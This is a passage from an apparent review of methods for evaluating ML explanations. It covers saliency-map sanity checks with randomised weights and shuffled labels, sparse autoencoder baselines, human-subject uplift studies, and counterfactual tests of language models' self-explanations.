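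By this standard, gradients give a user no useful information about an arbitrary differentiable function, and neither do SHAP values about an arbitrary decision tree. Explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple in the relevant way, which means small slopes and low curvature for gradients and shallow trees for SHAP. They can also become informative if the developer vouches that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

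A calculation shows what such an assumption adds. Suppose the slope at the input is 1. Without further knowledge, the output could start to fall immediately beyond it. If the curvature is never more than 2 in size, an increase of 0.5 in the feature must raise the output by at least

$$1 \times 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25$$

Günther and colleagues conclude that, without assurances of this kind, current explanations of individual outputs are meaningless for auditing and regulation. This conclusion is broader than their definition supports. An exact gradient rules out few functions overall, but it distinguishes $f$ from $g$ at the input, which may be all an applicant wants to know. Their result is a stronger objection to an auditor using one applicant's explanation to learn how the model treats everyone else.

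### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which avoids any error an explainer could introduce. For the two models above, one extra run each is enough. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 changes the output of $f$ from 1 to 1.01 and that of $g$ from 1 to 0.98.

Questions about many features at once need more runs. A radiologist might ask in what share of slightly altered X-rays a brighter tag raises the pneumonia score. The radiologist can draw altered copies at random, run the classifier on each with and without the brighter tag, and count. To estimate the share to within $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, a standard bound gives the number of copies as

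$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 copies, and keeping it within five points takes about 740, regardless of the number of pixels. Each copy needs two runs of the classifier, so the smaller error takes nearly 37,000 runs. At a hundredth of a second each, that is about six minutes, which is practical for a disputed diagnosis but not for every X-ray.

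They report that this direct approach can outperform many explainers that are more elaborate. The comparison is uneven in one respect, because an explainer can also suggest which question to ask. The queries also share a weakness of perturbation tests, since the altered X-rays may be off-distribution.

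## Comparing explanations of trained and randomised models

A radiologist can also test an explainer by running it on a classifier that has learned nothing. If the coloured X-ray looks the same for both this classifier and the hospital's, it doesn't explain what the hospital's classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and neither needs a ground truth explanation.

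### An explainer that only traces edges

An edge detector is a program that marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. On the X-ray it would trace the ribs, the outline of the heart, the shadow and the tag. It never runs the classifier, so it would draw the same picture whether the classifier relied on the tag, relied on the lung or looked for fractures. A radiologist who mistook this picture for an explanation of the pneumonia score might well find it convincing, because the lines follow things that matter in a diagnosis.

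Adebayo and colleagues compared several explainers' heat maps with the output of an edge detector. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Looking at a heat map is therefore a poor way to tell whether it depends on the model.

### The two tests

The first test randomises the model's weights:

1. Run the explainer on the trained network.
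2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and run the explainer on the same image again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original one.

A variant randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels had no relation to the images, and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared explanations of this network with explanations of one trained on the true labels.

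They ran the first test on Inception v3, a standard network for classifying ImageNet photographs, and both tests on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. The table includes Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
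| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected maps |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, outlines stayed | Signs changed, outlines stayed |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Changed, but still marked plausible parts |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and the two guided methods fail. Integrated Gradients is harder to classify because it multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. For example, if three pixels have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the baseline is black, and the trained network's average gradients are 2, 1 and 3, the attributions are 1.8, 0.1 and 0. If the random network's average gradients are −1, 2 and 1, its attributions are −0.9, 0.2 and 0. The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions is 1 if the signs are ignored and −0.5 if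 they are kept. In the experiment, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more stages. Many heat maps show only the size of the attributions, so a viewer could mistake the random network's map for the trained one's.

Even an untrained network can produce a gradient map that shows outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random three-by-three convolutional filter followed by a ReLU. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform grey area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, so the edge appears on the map.

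### What each outcome implies

If an explanation doesn't change when the model's weights are randomised, that counts against the explainer. The randomised network has none of what the trained one learned, so an explanation that is identical for both can't reflect the effects of training. This holds whether or not the trained network is erratic. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explainers that fail this test are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model, though they allow that the explanations may still carry some information about the network's architecture.

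A changed explanation proves much less than an unchanged one. An explainer that used the network's weights as the seed for a random image would produce a completely different image after any change in the weights, so it would pass without explaining anything. An explainer that computed correct attributions and then reversed every sign would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the two tests necessary but not sufficient.

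### Why noise scores well

The random picture would do more than pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that it would get close to the best possible score. One common measure of whether two maps $A$ and $B$ look alike is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For two patches with the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, it reduces to

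$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{2\sigma^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches and $C$ a small constant. Identical patches have a covariance of $\sigma^2$ and score 1. Patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score close to 0, which the test counts as a large change.

The gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is why gradient-based explainers do so well when trained and randomised models are compared. The score depends on both the effect of the random weights and the amount of noise in the maps, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

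*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for models of the Earth system, randomised all the weights with five different seeds and compared the trained model's explanations with those of the random models. As a control, it also compared the random models' explanations with one another. If an explainer returned pure noise, both comparisons would give equally low similarities. For Integrated Gradients, on a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other. Training had therefore affected the explanations in a way that noise alone can't account for. The study also compared the maps with the input, to catch explainers that merely copy it, and found almost no similarity in their spatial patterns.

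### What survives randomisation

The other main objection is that randomising weights may change the model less than expected. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still determine what information reaches them. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, such as a patch of lake, the upper layers can't either, and a faithful explainer should assign that patch no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an image network, and randomised the rest. They explained the resulting model with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, roughly in proportion to their contributions. In the explanations, the lake and grass remained irrelevant and the outline of a fish was still visible.

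They also prove that strongly active units tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. When the strong group raises the next unit's value, the chance that the weak group raises it by at least as much is only about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. In ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the scores before, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

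*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 network, and the maps of one explainer, SplitLRP, barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Because the lower layers were left intact, this result is weak evidence against the explainer. The paper treats the randomisation test as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings.

Rahnama similarly argues that the blame problem returns because a randomised network may still have meaningful structure to explain. He cites evidence that networks can memorise random labels and extract accurate knowledge from corrupted ones. This bears on the second test but not the first, because a network with only random weights has memorised nothing. The argument is a good one for shuffled labels. A network that has memorised "this zero is labelled 7" must still use the strokes, since the background is black in every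 image. An explainer that highlights the strokes both for this network and for one trained on the correct labels may therefore be right in both cases.

None of this fully defends Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. Its map of the trained network therefore contains nothing a user couldn't have got from an untrained one. This holds even if one argues that an edge map describes an untrained image network fairly well because such a network responds to edges.

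### Conflict with deletion tests

Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 regions with the highest attributions with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in tests that randomised the networks' weights. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They concede that altering images is also an imperfect test.

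The two results are compatible because objects usually have more edges than their surroundings. A map of edges could therefore often highlight regions whose removal lowers the score, even though it doesn't use the model. A good deletion score shows that the highlighted regions mattered, and the weight test shows whether the explanation depends on the model's weights. A user who wants to know if this classifier relies on the tag needs both tests.

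Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing a model should change its explanations. They advise using the test only to check whether randomising the weights affects the explanations, not to rank explainers that pass. They suggest excluding both the pixels that the lower layers don't respond to and the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections, but acknowledge that these corrections depend on the architecture and make the test less general.

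### Revised tasks and measures

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) traces some failures to the choice of images. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps for the trained and randomised networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper combines two objects in each image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The explainer should highlight a different object for each network, and its maps should also differ from those for a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both pass this version of the test. Guided Backpropagation can apparently show which of two separate objects a network uses, even though it fails to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on a picture of a single bird.

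Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM passed in the original experiment, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar after randomisation as those of the two guided methods. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives similarity figures for an image network before and after complete randomisation, from a sample of 28. Lower values mean a larger change, and unrelated rankings would share about 0.10 of their top tenth.

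| Explainer | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM (token version) | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| qZACH-ViT's own explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |

RISE seems to ignore the model's weights when judged by cosine similarity, but by the other two measures its maps for the trained and randomised models have nothing in common. The cosine is high because smooth maps with mostly positive values always point in nearly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.9999. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive explainer under every measure it used, but its own overlap figures show that RISE's top patches changed more.

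### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of vectors. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of versions with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

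Each autoencoder's score came from a sample of 100 of its vectors. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, was given texts in which a vector was active and wrote a description, for example "adjectives describing size". It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the vector. The scores for trained and random models were far closer to each other than to those of the control. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations followed broadly the same pattern.

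The description about size came from a random model with trained embeddings. In the examples, the vector was active only on the word "small". A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a vector for it and a language model can describe that vector. The description is fairly accurate, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned to compute.

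Guided Backpropagation's explanations stayed the same when the model was randomised, but here the explanations differed and their scores stayed the same. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each vector's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some vectors that responded to many different words still had accurate descriptions. In random models, vectors in every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. They say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

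Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each vector is active, and a decoder, which holds the vectors. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and the settings differ slightly between rows.

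| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one vector (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

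Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all four measures. That holds for the soft-frozen version, but training can still change its vectors substantially. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions fell well short on reconstruction and editing, so those measures do capture some of what training adds. Testing how well a single vector detects a concept hardly captures it, because with 73,728 vectors to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

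Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with a known ground truth is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors, some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder all reached a reconstruction score of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the vectors and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered vectors were among the most frequently active. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated rather than of autoencoders themselves.

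*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends to most ways of interpreting networks. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found with standard methods that parts of its brain predicted social emotions. The paper wants researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative and to state the uncertainty. In the simplest case, the alternative is that training made no difference. A researcher computes a score for the trained network and for $m$ random ones, counts the number $r$ of random networks that score at least as high, and takes

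$$p = \frac{r + 1}{m + 1}$$

as the probability of so high a rank by chance. Beating 19 random networks gives a p-value of 0.05. With five, as many as *GNN-VIEW* used, it can't fall below 0.17.

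## Measuring what explanations let people do

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that the explanation helps a radiologist. To test that, experimenters can give people a task with and without explanations and measure how well they do. The gain in performance is the explanation's *uplift*. If radiologists recognise 50% of faulty classifiers without coloured X-rays and 65% with them, the uplift is 15 percentage points. To calculate it, experimenters need to know the right answers to the task, but they don't need a ground truth explanation.

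### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. Radiologists would diagnose patients with the classifier's help, and the experimenters would count their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explainer with explanations that people write, such as a colleague's comments on the X-ray.
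- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay volunteers could predict whether the classifier will report pneumonia, for example. They cost less than radiologists and are easier to recruit in large numbers.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses a formal measure and no people. Deletion tests and AXE belong here.

Rahnama's summary swaps the first two levels, assigning experts to human-grounded evaluation and lay people to application-grounded evaluation. The swap matters because Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in application-grounded evaluation as strong evidence, since it directly tests what the system is for. They consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or measure.

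Experiments with people mostly use one of four tasks:

| Task | What the participant does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for an input | The model's actual output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an explained output and predicts the output for an altered input | The model's actual output for the altered input |
| Fault detection | Judges whether a model is fit for use | Whether the experimenters built in a fault |
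| Decision-making | Makes a decision with the model's help | The right decision, such as the right diagnosis |

The first two tasks measure *simulatability*, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described counterfactual simulation as asking participants what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later experimenters found it easier to supply the altered input themselves and ask participants to predict the output.

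### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME's explanations, for instance, can include the predicted probability, so a participant only has to read it off. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
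2. The participant predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual version, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the copy, then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose the forward test's inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who ignored the model and gave the true label would therefore score 50%.

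The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of networks that judged whether film reviews were positive or whether people in census records earned over $50,000. The study tested five types of explanation. Two were LIME and Anchor, which finds a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. The third, a "decision boundary" method, shows a series of edits that reverses the output. The fourth showed the most similar prototype, a typical case that the network had learned, and the fifth combined the other four.

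Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for census records. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points, with statistically significant results in bold. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
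| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are wide, at 8 to 13 points, so the explanations may have helped in more cases than the two in bold. But with 20 results and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The participants also answered the same questions twice, always with explanations the second time, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Comparing them with a group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much.

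Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Participants gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations did not clearly improve their predictions.

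### Finding faulty models

Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still not notice that the model relies on the wrong features. In a 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

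Testers gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three explainers. A model trained on some wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but testers rejected it mostly because its predictions were wrong, not because of the heat maps. A model that had learned to rely on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most testers who saw its heat maps said the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the model.

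These testers had received the clue and noticed it. But their hesitation may have been reasonable, because they had no way to tell whether the model or the explainer was at fault. All the testers saw heat maps, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would have rated the models without them.

In their 2022 study of unknown spurious signals, Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw only the model's predictions. They also warned some of the 200 participants that the models might rely on spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as a tag, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

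| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who were warned and given TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad looks slightly better when compared with no explanation. Without a warning, it lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point and left the sound model's unchanged. Training-point ranking lowered both ratings by a point, so it made participants more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart. An experiment with only faulty models would have scored the two explainers equally. However, these are medians on a five-point scale, so a few different answers can move one by a whole point.

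### Making decisions with a model's help

An explanation that shows people how a model works might be expected to help them notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some participants had a model that used all eight, and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of each group saw the model's formula. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the price.

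In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula. Following them would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants who could see a formula corrected for this increase less than those who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

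Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out the layout in another experiment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In a further experiment, participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and those shown a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. So a formula that helped people predict the model's output could also make them worse at catching its errors, depending on when and how they saw the formula.

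*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with a real decision. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations.

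| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer:** accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Own decision:** accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy between explanations that used photographs of similar meals and those that listed ingredients. In the real task, people were much better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they had the photographs, but they trusted the AI less. A designer who chose by the real task's trust ratings would have picked the ingredient lists, which helped people less in overruling mistakes.

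Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while people making their own decision can skip it. Eleven other participants did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made them pay more attention.

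Explanations improved people's accuracy in the real task from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. But the comparison group had only 19 people, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

The benefit also depends on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. In one, people looked for deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged the sentiment of texts, and explanations made little difference. The reanalysis found that the explanations in the sentiment task had offered hardly any information that people's own judgements lacked. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing.

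### The participant as a suspect

Poor results in these experiments could also be the participants' fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* found that explanations can contain information about unknown signals, so the 2022 participants who accepted a faulty model may have overlooked such information in their explanations.

Participants may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, includes ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance as they worked on tasks such as predicting reoffending and screening baggage. With feedback, participants can find out how far to rely on an explanation.

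A group that gets no explanations shows what people can do from the model's outputs alone. Giving another group a *placebo explanation*, which looks real but contains no information about the model, separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving one. For X-rays, the placebo could be a picture with random patches coloured in. Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56, but their study had no placebo group, so people may have responded only to the presence of an explanation.

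A *crossed design* combines these controls with sound and faulty models and with faithful and misleading explanations. Suppose a hospital builds two pneumonia classifiers, a sound one that relies on the lung and a faulty one that relies on the tag. The hospital knows what each classifier uses, so it can draw the explanations by hand. A faithful explanation colours the lung for the sound model and the tag for the faulty one, and a misleading explanation swaps the two. The hospital randomly assigns radiologists to the eight combinations and asks whether they would reject the classifier. The numbers are invented, and the last column averages the correct verdicts on the two models.

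| Explanation | Reject the sound model | Reject the faulty model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| Placebo | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| Faithful | 15% | 65% | 75% |
| Misleading | 55% | 20% | 32.5% |

Each comparison isolates a different effect:

- **No explanation and placebo.** The placebo raises rejections of both models by five points. Any coloured picture makes the radiologists slightly more suspicious, but it doesn't help them tell the models apart.
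- **Placebo and faithful explanation.** Correct verdicts rise from 55% to 75%. This gain of 20 points comes from the content of the explanation.
- **Faithful and misleading explanation.** The models are the same and chance decides who sees which explanation, so the fall from 75% to 32.5% is due to the explanation.
- **Sound and faulty model with the same picture.** When the tag is coloured, 65% reject the faulty model and 55% reject the sound one. The radiologists mostly go by the picture and can barely tell when it is wrong.

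Even with a faithful explanation, the radiologists reach the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. Since the explanation marks the right region, these errors come from the radiologists or from how the hospital presents the picture. The hospital could investigate further by asking the radiologists what they think the picture shows, or by training them to read it.

The hospital can then add LIME as a fifth row. Suppose radiologists with LIME's pictures give correct verdicts 60% of the time, 15 points below the rate with the faithful explanation. If the two kinds of picture are equally easy to read, LIME is responsible for that gap. Improving LIME could recover at most those 15 points, while the other 25 would require better training or a better display. If the hospital had tested only LIME on the faulty model, it couldn't have separated the 15 points from the 25.

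Like other tests on models with known faults, this design may not show how radiologists would respond to a fault that nobody planted. It also needs many participants. With 100 radiologists in each of the eight groups, a rejection rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the placebo's effect of five points could easily be due to chance.

### Usefulness and truth

People can predict a model better from a false explanation than from a true one. Suppose the developer of the eight-feature apartment model gives users the two-feature formula to explain it. The explanation is false, because the maintenance fee and five other features also affect the predicted price. But on the ten ordinary test apartments, the two models' predictions agreed to the nearest $100,000. In the experiments, participants who saw the two-feature formula guessed their model's predictions best, and those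 who saw the eight-feature formula guessed theirs worst, even worse than participants who saw no formula. Users would therefore probably predict the eight-feature model better with the two-feature formula than with the model's own.

A counterfactual test might expose the false explanation, depending on which feature the tester changes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, so if the tester adds a bathroom, a user with the false formula correctly expects the price to rise by $350,000. But if the tester sharply raises the maintenance fee, the same user wrongly expects no change. An explanation that lets users predict correctly across many kinds of changes is more likely to be true of the model's outputs, though it could still misdescribe the mechanism.

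The eight-feature formula also shows that a faithful explanation can be of little use. It describes its model completely and exactly, but people did poorly with it, probably because they struggle to combine eight numbers in their heads. Other faithful explanations are easy to read but don't help with the prediction people have to make. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a review described a film as "bittersweet", and Anchor gave the presence of this word as the condition for the network classifying the review as positive. Participants then had to predict the network's output for a copy in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet", along with two other changes. Anchor's rule may well have been correct, but it applied only to texts containing "bittersweet".

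Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add two cases in which an accurate explanation doesn't help the person who receives it. A heat map of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping to decide what to do about it. A rejected loan applicant may learn, truthfully, that the model would have approved someone younger, but applicants can't change their age.

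An explanation's usefulness also depends on whose goal the experimenters measure. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it. The misleading explanation would be more useful to a company that wanted customers to accept its model, but worse than no explanation for someone trying to find the bias.

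### Linking automatic measures to human performance

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and machine learning researchers rarely run them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. They checked a sample of 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

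Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. About three quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 12% had run user studies, and 35% had used quantitative measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore the existing measures because nobody has shown that these measures matter for practical work. The survey doesn't establish this, since the measures might also be unfamiliar or hard to apply.

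They propose treating each automatic measure as a hypothesis about a particular task. A hospital that wants to use deletion scores would first have to show that explainers with higher scores help its radiologists reject more faulty classifiers. If they do, the hospital could screen new explainers with the deletion test and run experiments with radiologists only on the most promising ones. If the scores were unrelated to the radiologists' performance, the hospital would need a different measure, even if the scores were precise.

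For example, suppose the hospital tests four explainers, with these invented results:

| Explainer | Deletion score | Uplift in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2 points |
| B | 0.62 | 14 points |
| C | 0.55 | 9 points |
| D | 0.40 | 1 point |

The deletion test correctly ranks D last, but it would have led the hospital to choose A over the much more helpful B. Four explainers are also too few to validate a measure with much confidence. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance once in 24 times.

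A validated measure would still need rechecking when the task changes. In the apartment experiments, the presentation that was best for predicting a model could be worse for noticing its mistakes, so a measure that tracks one kind of performance may fail for the other. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that automatic measures can't fully replace experiments with people, and that tying measures to tasks doesn't fully solve the problem of grounding explanations in the model's internals. If radiologists did well with a simple but false explanation, a measure validated on their performance could give high scores to similar explanations, so the hospital would still have to test the explanation's claims on the model itself.

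## Measuring whether explanations help predict language models

When a language model explains an answer in prose, the explanation usually implies something about its answers to other prompts. If a model writes that it called a patient high-risk because of her age, the same record with a lower age should get a different answer, or at least get the original answer less often. A hospital can check this by running the model on the altered record. Experimenters had already tried this test, called counterfactual simulation, with people and simpler models. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied it to free-form explanations by language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023).

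In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would therefore expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, yet it gave the reader a false idea of the model.

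Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two properties. *Precision* is the share of altered questions on which the model does what the explanation implies:

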